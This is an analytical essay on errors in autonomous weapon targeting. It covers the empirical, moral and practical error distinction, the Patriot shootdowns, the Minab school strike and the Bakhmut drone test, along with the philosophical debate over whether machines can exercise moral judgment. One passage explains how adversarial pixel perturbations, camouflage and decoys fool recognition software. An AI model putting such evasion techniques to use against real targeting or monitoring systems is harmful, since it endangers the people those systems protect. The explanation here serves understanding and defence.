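# Empirical, moral and practical errors in autonomous targeting, and how they trade off

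## Targeting decisions and the three kinds of error

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles, and philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have disputed for well over ten years how much further to take them. Much of the dispute concerns errors. A weapon can mistake a tractor for a tank, attack when it should hold fire even though it has identified everything in the scene correctly, or select the right target but hit the house next door.

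Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) introduced the terms empirical, moral and practical error for these failures in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They opposed autonomous weapons, and they needed the distinction to address the possibility that a machine with no moral judgment might still carry out fewer wrongful attacks than a soldier. A wrongful attack here is one that harms people or objects it was not permissible to harm, whatever kind of error caused it.

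### Autonomous, remotely piloted and advisory systems

The definition requires a weapon to both select and engage targets. Selecting a target means picking out one object among those present, and engaging it means attacking it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, describes a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot but fires only at a target that a person has selected. The rifle engages targets but does not select them, so it falls outside the definition. A sentry gun that fires on anything moving within a set area does both, even though its commander can switch it off.

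Military writers describe the same difference by a person's place in the decision "loop". A pistol keeps its user in the loop because it fires only when the user pulls the trigger. A person is on the loop when the machine decides some things and the person can always step in. An AWS leaves the person out of the loop, at least between activation and impact. *Warfare* puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors in this group because a human may supervise them but cannot monitor and react at anything like their speed.

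A remotely piloted aircraft is not an AWS, however far away its crew is, because the crew watches the video, picks the target and fires. But a drone can become an AWS partway through a flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes what manufacturers call "last mile" autonomy, which lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertises a module that keeps aiming at a target, even a moving one, with no connection to the pilot. A drone that only engages a target the pilot chose before the link failed is still not an AWS, but it becomes one if it has to find a target for itself.

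Decision-support software proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve and does not attack by itself. The usual examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it, gives individuals a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of residence, and ranks them by inferred threat. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike. Such a system can misidentify a person just as an AWS can, but the operator has a chance to catch the mistake. That chance shrinks as operators get used to accepting what the screen shows, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

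Autonomous weapons do not have autonomy in the sense that people do. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, argues that moral autonomy means choosing one's own principles and goals, while weapons inherit their goals from people. They can malfunction or make mistakes, but they cannot commit war crimes. Calling a machine's verdict a moral error therefore describes the verdict and assigns no guilt to the machine.

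### What is in use

Most autonomous weapons in service attack one class of target. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over a limited area, searches for enemy radars and dives on them. Wood and colleagues give two more examples, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can pick a particular vessel out of a group. More ambitious systems are still being tested. Centaur, software made by the German firm Helsing, has flown a Saab Gripen-E fighter against a second, piloted Gripen, with a human supervisor aboard the aircraft it was flying.

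Evidence about autonomous weapons that hunt people is much thinner. The case that drew the most attention is a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, which *New Scientist* reported in June 2026, about two years after it took place. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center, described it at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. The most detailed account is Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian retelling of the *New Scientist* article. It says that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a fully autonomous mode named "Terminator" over a set stretch of the front. They were to destroy whatever their recognition software detected, and the operators had no video and no means of intervening. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted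 in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

Piloted drones later found the dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, but nobody has video of the strikes. Glavcom reports several dead, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two and qualifies the whole story with "if true". That caution seems right, since the account comes from a manufacturer describing his own product, and the retellings all go back to one article. It is still better evidence than there was before. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed a death.

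Kokhanovskyy also said the method had seen no large-scale use, because Ukraine's Ministry of Defence forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment who had no part in the test, told *New Scientist* that his own unit always keeps an operator in the loop. Activists at the UN weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026 said that, worldwide, drones that strike independently have appeared in a few places but have not been widely rolled out, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in* (2026).

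One of those places is Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, and that it flew with no link to any operator, steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

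### One attack, step by step

Military staffs often describe combat decisions with American colonel John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. Dividing the process into six steps is more useful for finding out where an attack went wrong. Suppose a drone is searching farmland for mobile rocket launchers.

An autonomous weapon first observes its surroundings through cameras and other sensors. The raw data might show a warm, box-shaped vehicle at the edge of a wood, a farmhouse eighty metres away, and two upright figures moving between them. Next, software identifies these objects by sorting the data into categories and attaching a probability to each. The vehicle may be a launcher or a lorry with a crane, and the figures may be its crew or people who live in the farmhouse. The third step is to judge whether an attack is permissible. A launcher is a lawful target, but the people in the farmhouse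 are not, and the harm to them must be acceptable relative to what the army gains by destroying the launcher, which is less rocket fire on its own positions.

The fourth step is choosing the means, which includes deciding which munition to use, from what angle, and whether to strike now or in ten minutes, when the two figures may have gone. This choice can reopen the previous step, because an attack that would be impermissible with a larger warhead may be permissible with a smaller one. The next step is release, when a missile leaves its rail or a one-way drone begins its dive. The last is impact, seconds or minutes later, in a scene that may have changed. Some systems also assess the damage afterwards, and someone who relies on a wrong assessment may order a second strike on a target that no longer exists.

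With most existing weapons, a person makes the judgments before launch. A commander who sends a Harpy over a valley has already decided that radars there are worth destroying and that the danger to anyone nearby is acceptable. The munition only looks for a matching radar signal. Iron Dome's radar detects an object, and the system uses features such as direction and speed to decide whether to intercept it. This works reasonably well because an incoming rocket carries no people, so the decision depends almost entirely on physics.

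The Bakhmut test applied the same arrangement to people. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the only judgment was the choice of area, and recognition was enough to trigger an attack. A soldier trying to surrender would presumably have been killed like the rest, because the drones would have had no later step at which the attack could be stopped.

### The rules an attack has to meet

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, matter most for targeting. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and choose means that spare civilians, and to call off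 the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

These rules depend on different steps. Distinction relies heavily on identification, though someone must also decide what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality requires a factual estimate of how many people are in the farmhouse, and then a comparison between their lives and a launcher, which can't be made by measurement. Precaution applies throughout the sequence, up to the last moment when a person or machine can still divert the weapon.

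Purves and colleagues argue mainly from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight, which has its own versions of distinction and proportionality. In the definitions below, "permissible" can mean either legally or morally permissible, and the two usually agree in simple cases.

### Why the philosophers needed the distinction

John Danaher, who writes on law and philosophy, set out Purves and colleagues' 2015 argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He says they were dissatisfied with the usual objections to AWS for two reasons. Many of the objections depend on defects in current technology, which engineers may fix. Many would also count against driverless cars, which few people want to ban.

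They therefore looked for objections that better equipment could not remove, and offered two. One is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a complete set of rules, so a programmed machine cannot exercise it. The other is that whoever kills in war must act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do.

A critic can accept the first of these but think it matters little, because many of soldiers' mistakes have nothing to do with moral judgment: the soldier is tired, cannot see well, or fires a second too late. Danaher illustrates this reply with invented numbers. A soldier who has sound moral judgment, but is slow and poor at identifying what is in front of him, picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons at all does so 5% of the time. It would be odd to prefer the soldier merely because his judgment is sound, especially since real soldiers'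 judgment is often unsound too.

To state this reply, Purves and colleagues had to separate mistakes that call for moral judgment from those that do not. They conceded that machines might well make fewer empirical and practical errors and that the reply has some force, then fell back on their second objection. The concession limits their first objection, which applies only to moral errors, while better sensors and faster steering can keep reducing the other two kinds. How much the first objection weighs against deployment then depends on what share of wrongful attacks moral errors make up, which philosophy alone cannot settle.

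### The three definitions

An empirical error is a failure to detect a fact that bears on whether an attack is permissible, or a false detection of one. For example, the drone over the farmland mistakes a lorry with a crane for a rocket launcher and destroys it. Danaher's summary mentions only failures to detect, but falsely detecting a launcher does at least as much harm as overlooking a child. Getting a van's colour wrong counts as an empirical error only if the colour bears on permissibility, for instance by marking the van as an ambulance.

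A system makes a moral error when it has the relevant facts right but makes the wrong decision about whether to attack. Better cameras would not prevent this kind of error. For example, a system might correctly identify a single enemy lookout on the roof of a clinic, count forty patients inside, and predict that a bomb will bring the building down, and still drop the bomb.

Danaher writes at one point that a machine which conforms to morality without acting for moral reasons would "continue to make moral mistakes". That does not follow if a moral mistake is a wrong verdict, because a system can reach right verdicts without having reasons, much as a pocket calculator gets sums right. It is debatable whether right verdicts are enough, but counting every verdict of such a machine as an error would assume that they are not, and would make any comparison of error rates pointless.

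A practical error is carrying out a sound decision badly, for example too late, too early or in the wrong place. The drone rightly decides to attack an ammunition truck on an empty road, but releases its missile four seconds late and hits the truck as it passes a bus.

The Zaporizhzhia strike, in which the drone hit a building on its way to a filling station, is this kind of error only if the decision to attack was sound. If the filling station was not a lawful target, or if destroying it would have put too many civilians at risk, the attack was already wrong when it was launched, and the bad flying only changed where the harm occurred.

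### A principle, a fact and an action

An old model of decision, which philosophers call the practical syllogism, has the same three parts. Aristotle compared acting on reasons to drawing a conclusion from two premises. One premise is general, such as "everything sweet ought to be tasted", and the other is particular, such as "this is sweet". Someone who accepts both premises tastes the sweet thing, unless something prevents them. The pattern applies to the drone as follows.

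- Principle: attack rocket launchers where the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
- Fact: this is a rocket launcher, and nobody else is near it.
- Action: the drone strikes the launcher.

An empirical error is a falsehood in the second line, and a practical error is a fault in the third. Moral errors belong with the first line, but they can arise in two ways. The principle may be a bad one, such as "attack everything in this area", or the system may apply a good one badly, for instance by treating harm to forty patients as not excessive.

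The model fits imperfectly in two places. Aristotle held that the conclusion of the syllogism is the action itself, with no separate decision before it. But a practical error is an action that fails to match a decision, so the third line has to contain both a verdict and its execution. The first line is also a problem, because applying its principle depends mostly on what counts as "excessive". Philosophers who deny that anyone can codify moral judgment would say that no rewriting of the principle, however long, will get rid of words like that.

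## Empirical errors: getting the facts wrong

An empirical error has to concern a fact that bears on whether an attack is permissible. A fact does so if changing it alone could make a permissible attack impermissible, or the reverse. One such fact is whether a bus is carrying troops or schoolchildren.

Under this definition, an empirical error need not involve fault or harm. If a child is hiding in a cellar where no sensor could have found her, an attack based on the assumption that the house is empty still rests on an empirical error. A drone that misidentifies a tractor as a tank also makes an empirical error, even if it loses power before it attacks. A count of empirical errors therefore differs from a count of wrongful attacks, even before anyone adds moral and practical errors.

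### The facts an attack depends on

The decision to attack an object depends first on what the object is. Vehicles and weapons are the easiest for software to recognize because they have fairly stable shapes. Buildings are harder because most of them become military objectives only through their use, and an army can move out and a clinic move in without changing the building's shape.

It also matters who is present and what they are doing. Many fighters wear no uniform, and civilians lose protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. A man carrying a long tube may be bringing a mortar to its crew or a pipe to a well, and a single image may not show which. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Raised hands suggest surrender and lying still suggests a disabling wound, although a sniper may also lie still.

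The blast area may also include people no camera can show. A yard can look empty while a family is indoors, and someone has to infer their presence from parked cars, washing on a line or a record of who lives in the house.

Better sensors help much more with some of these facts than with others. A sharper camera can distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but it can't see through a roof. The concession that machines may eventually make fewer empirical errors than soldiers is therefore easiest to accept when the errors concern vehicles and weapons, and hardest when they concern people.

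### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a drone surveys 100 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers and 80 are civilian lorries. Its software labels 25 vehicles as launchers, 18 correctly and 7 wrongly. The 7 lorries are false positives, meaning protected objects taken for lawful targets. The 2 launchers it labels as lorries are false negatives. The software therefore classifies 91 vehicles correctly. Software that found only 11 of the launchers but mislabelled no lorries would also classify 91 correctly, without putting any lorry driver in danger.

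False negatives also cause harm. In the second case nine launchers survive, and their crews may later shell a town. But failing to attack a launcher is not a wrongful attack. Designers can trade false negatives for false positives, or the reverse, by moving the attack threshold, which is the probability above which the system attacks. The number of each error also depends on how common lawful targets are.

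Overlooking a bystander fits neither label. A drone that correctly identifies a launcher but misses the child beside it has not mistaken either of them for something else. The attack may still be wrongful, and a test that counts only correctly identified vehicles will not detect the error.

### How recognition software goes wrong

Engineers train recognition software on labelled images, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. One algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to bring AI into targeting. Training produces a statistical link between patterns of pixels and a word such as "tank". The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) compares training to a small child learning to tell makes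 of car apart. It argues that algorithms can identify more objects than people can, though not necessarily more accurately.

Some errors begin in the sensor. In a satellite image with thirty-centimetre pixels, a car covers about fifteen pixels by six, and a person seen from above covers one or two. Infrared cameras work at night but record heat, so they may not show the red cross painted on an ambulance. Smoke and dust obscure further detail.

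Other errors come from training images that do not resemble the battlefield. Manson found that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow, and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel's general explanation, from a 2021 study of data problems for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He wrote that battlefield conditions will always vary more than the limited data used to build and check a system, because battlefields are harsh and changeable and the enemy is trying to mislead whoever is watching.

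Camouflage can make a targeting system miss real targets (false negatives), and decoys can make it attack fake ones (false positives). Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, the Ukrainian company whose founder described the Bakhmut test. He told Military Times, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A decoy such as a plywood launcher draws fire, which endangers anyone living next to it even though there is no real target there.

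An enemy can also exploit the arithmetic inside a classifier. Take a simple one that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "launcher". A 500 by 500 image has 250,000 pixels. If a typical weight is 0.001, changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range in whichever direction reduces the score will lower it by 250,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2.5. That can be enough to put another category ahead, even though a person would see no difference between the two images. Modern networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. Exploiting it is easiest for someone who has a copy of the software. It is harder on a real vehicle than in a digital file, because the camera's angle and distance keep changing, but it is still possible. In 2017 a group at MIT 3D-printed a plastic turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

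Concern about these weaknesses extends beyond opponents of autonomous weapons. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, an article in a US Air Force journal, Browne, Harp and colleagues name perception, data and adversarial vulnerability as fundamental problems that undermine the feasibility of autonomous combat aircraft.

### What the tests found

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), citing a Bloomberg report, describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. These are the figures people quote most often, and they are several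 years old. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

Those percentages are a poor measure of wrongful attacks because they do not separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks. They are also out of date. The 60% figure, which Military Times still gave in the present tense in March 2026, is for software from at least two years earlier, and engineers have had time to retrain it.

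The US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 is more revealing because it came with an explanation. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports that an experimental program did well under perfect conditions and then failed after a subtle change. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and the testers then gave it several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. Militaries often have many images of one type and very few of another. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which is too strong for an experiment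 with a changed viewpoint.

Confidence here is a number the software attaches to each identification. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 identifications marked 90% are correct. In Simpson's test, anyone who trusted the number would have expected ten mistakes per hundred identifications, but the software made seventy-five.

Many classifiers calculate confidence in a way that can give a high figure to an object outside all their categories. They give each category a score, raise the number *e* to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier has only three categories, launchers, lorries and buses, and is shown a combine harvester. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the share for "launcher" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94%. The share is this high because the harvester resembles a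 launcher more than it resembles a lorry or a bus, and the formula has no option for "none of these".

Nobody seems to have published a recognition test with its design and numerical results in 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence consists of Manson's figures and statements like Matviyuk's, and neither shows how often current software mistakes a protected person for a target. Armies probably have better numbers and keep them secret.

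### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer sorts them into types, and it can fire automatically or on a person's command. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, one battery's computer classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were about to be hit, so they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet, and both people aboard died.

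Brookings, drawing on several inquiries, reports that a Royal Air Force board blamed a combination of factors, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. Two safeguards had also failed. The battery never picked up the signal identifying the Tornado as friendly, either because the jet was not sending it or because the battery could not receive it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew radioed headquarters through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

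American planners had expected heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to react, so they had prepared the Patriot batteries to operate with considerable autonomy. The attacks never came on that scale. A Defense Science Board task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first thirty days that Patriots might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. With so many friendly aircraft overhead, Patriots were likely to hit one even if they rarely misclassified aircraft.

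In a second fatal shootdown, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, and the pilot died. Having a person in the loop did not prevent the shootdown. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the incidents, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

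By 2020 the army had changed its rules so that crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. Crews can choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically choose automatic. But the mode depends on what the object appears to be, and in 2003 the computer misidentified the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles of these two kinds. If the software made the same mistakes today, the new rule might not protect either aircraft.

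### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said it happened at 10.45 am, an hour after the air strikes began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the fullest account of the causes, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, and Lawfare at least 175.

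The missiles appear to have hit the site their operators aimed at, but the target record still listed the school there as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty's analysis of satellite images showed that the building had been part of a Guard naval compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, and by 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

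At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a product of the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the pitch were already there, so old images alone can't explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at the images closely or nobody asked whether the label was still correct.

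The decision to strike came through Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which, according to Military Times, ranks targets by strategic importance. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its outdated label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists. Before this attack, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

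Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, so an automatic check could plausibly have caught the Minab record too.

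Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already weakened another check by cutting the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school. It is also unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

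Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame. They are right that the false fact came from people. Nothing in the reporting suggests that software misidentified the school as a barracks from an image, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the evidence does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack it. But the software also contributed, because it carried an old human mistake through the process much faster, at a time when fewer people were checking and some of them believed that the software was doing the checking.

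This account comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously. By 5 March, Reuters had reported that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October, its leaders intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The full report could change how much weight each cause deserves.

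### Why machine mistakes are harder to foresee

People misidentify targets for reasons that other people can imagine, such as being tired or frightened, or seeing what they expect to see. In August 2021, an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their target. An experienced officer could have warned that such mistakes happen in the days after an attack on one's own troops.

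Recognition software makes different mistakes from people. It can recognise a missile from the side but fail when shown several from above, and it can do much better against a yellow background than a green one. Neither change would make much difference to a soldier. The software relies on whatever features separated the categories in its training images, and these may have nothing to do with what defines a tank. Knowing what an object looks like is therefore not enough to predict where the software will fail.

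Holland Michel asked for a way to separate "known unknown" from "unknown unknown" data problems. Snow is now a known problem, so engineers can collect snowy images and test for it. They cannot do this for conditions nobody has thought of. One response is to keep each system's job narrow. Luke Cropsey, who led the US Air Force's work on its battle network, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators with a narrow application still have a fairly good intuition about what the results should look like, and can question the ones that seem off. With an AWS, operators no longer make that check.

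Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. If ten sentries each have a 10% chance of mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake is one in ten billion. Ten drones with identical software and nearly identical views may all make it together 10% of the time. Soldiers' mistakes are not independent either, since they share briefings and rumours, and at Minab a whole staff relied on one bad record. But soldiers differ from each other more than copies of a program do.

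Machines have some advantages in avoiding and correcting these errors. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, points out that an uncrewed system can wait or move closer for a better look because it risks only itself. The Patriot crew could do neither, because they thought a missile was coming at them. Engineers can also rerun software on the images it misidentified and correct every copy, which nobody can do with soldiers. But someone has to discover the mistake first, which is hard when the weapons send back no video, as in the Bakhmut test.

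## Moral errors: judging wrongly with the facts right

A system can have every relevant fact right and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a drone finds an enemy army lorry parked at night beside a block of flats. Its software correctly identifies the lorry and its cargo of blankets, and correctly estimates that thirty people are asleep in the flats and that the drone's only bomb will kill about twenty of them. If the drone attacks anyway, it makes a moral error, because killing about twenty people to destroy a load of blankets is plainly excessive.

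One way to recognise a moral error is to imagine correcting every factual error in the system and running the decision again. The original mistake was empirical if the new verdict is right, and moral if it is still wrong.

Many real cases are less clear than the blankets example. If the lorry were a rocket launcher that had been shelling a town, experienced officers might disagree about whether twenty deaths were excessive, and no treaty sets a number. US forces have used a "non-combatant casualty value", the civilian toll that planners expect from a strike, to determine who must approve the strike, but not whether the harm would be excessive. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008 a value of 35 could send a proposed urban strike as far up as the Secretary of Defense. Anyone counting moral errors therefore has to stick to clear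 cases or say whose judgment serves as the standard.

A system can also make a moral error by holding fire, but only if the attack was required, for instance because a launcher is about to fire on a town and nothing else can stop it. Being permitted to attack a target does not create a duty to attack it, so a drone that spares a lawful target has usually done nothing wrong.

### Wrong verdicts and missing reasons

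Writers on autonomous weapons use "moral mistake" for two failures. Some mean a wrong verdict on whether to attack, while others mean any verdict, even a right one, that the system did not reach for moral reasons. Danaher conflates the two in remarking that a machine without moral reasons would continue to make moral mistakes.

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, similarly distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. He uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's definition, under which someone follows a rule only if they accept it and that acceptance explains what they do. Schieman notes that while typing his article he complied with countless rules he was not following, including an imaginary one that requires wearing shoes at the computer. A weapon could likewise comply with the ban on attacking civilians without following it.

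The two ways of counting can rank a machine and a soldier in opposite orders. Suppose each decides 1,000 cases with all the facts supplied correctly. The machine gets 10 verdicts wrong, and the soldier gets 50 wrong. The machine never decides for moral reasons, while the soldier does so in 900 cases. If an error is a wrong verdict, the machine's error rate is 1% and the soldier's is 5%. If an error is a verdict not reached for moral reasons, the machine's rate is 100% and the soldier's is 10%. Even if engineers eliminated the machine's wrong verdicts, its error rate by the second definition would still be 100%.

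A moral error, as defined here, is a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts add to the number of wrongful attacks, and an observer can check them without deciding whether a machine has reasons. Some philosophers hold that killing without moral reasons is objectionable in itself. That objection applies to a machine's right verdicts as much as to its wrong ones, so it holds whatever the machine's error rate.

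### The anti-codifiability argument

Purves and colleagues' first objection to autonomous weapons concerns the ability to judge. It has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete set of rules.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

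Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first premise, which they treat as following from how programming works. A computer carries out instructions, so a programmer who wants it to judge has to express judgment as instructions. Purves and colleagues rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence research, who argued that computers need explicit, separate rules and that such rules could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint may see that a driver is frightened rather than hostile but be unable to explain how.

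They draw on moral philosophy for the second premise. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He credited Aristotle with the view that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". For example, the rule "fire on armed men who approach your lines" sounds reasonable until a man approaches with a rifle over his shoulder and a white cloth in his hand. An exception for white cloths works until someone uses one to get close enough to attack.

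Jonathan Dancy went further and argued for moral particularism, the view that general principles play no part in moral judgment because whether a consideration counts for or against an act depends on the case. For example, the fact that an attack will break the enemy's morale counts in its favour when the target is an artillery regiment, but against it when the method is to terrify the soldiers' families.

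The premise does not depend on particularism. Purves and colleagues also quote philosophers who believe in general principles. John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who defends rule-based morality, accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and judgment.

Schieman finds the same difficulty in the law of war, which already consists of written rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. What this rule demands depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. Other rules can be understood only alongside the rest of the law. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, though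 the word "assassination" does not appear in the sentence.

Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian cars even when they seemed to be carrying wounded people, partly because fighters used such cars to recover weapons. A program that checked only for the emblem would treat a car carrying a dying man as a permissible target. The rule doesn't state what the emblem is for or how often such cars carry weapons, and whether the car should be a target depends on both.

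Schieman draws a more modest conclusion than Purves and colleagues. He thinks following the law is much harder than engineers assume, but he doesn't call it impossible for machines, since humans manage it.

### Where the argument is open to attack

Danaher rejects the first premise. A machine-learning system finds patterns in a large set of sample cases, so its programmers write a learning procedure instead of moral rules. He also mentions copying a human brain in silicon, which would not need a list of rules either, though that technique is still at an early stage.

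How well this reply works depends on what "codify" means. If codifying moral judgment means finding any procedure a computer could run to reproduce it, the first premise is true of learning systems too, because a trained system is still a program, made of numbers and exact instructions for combining them. But the second premise then means that no such procedure exists, and McDowell's point about written codes does not show that. If codifying means writing down rules that people could read and apply, McDowell does support the second premise, but the first is false, because learning systems can do without such rules. The argument therefore needs "codify" to mean different things in its two premises.

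Purves and colleagues have a further reason for thinking that no computer could judge. They take no position on what moral judgment requires, but mention conscious experience, practical wisdom, and the habit of adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they fit together. They doubt that a programmed machine could have any of these, and note that few philosophers of mind expect a robot to be conscious. This would fill the gap, but the objection would then depend mostly on what minds are and little on the claim about codes.

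They also anticipate the complaint that their objection fails their own standard. They had criticised other objections for depending on the current state of technology, and theirs depends on two claims that could turn out to be false. They reply that these claims concern what is possible in principle. If the claims are true, they hold for every future machine.

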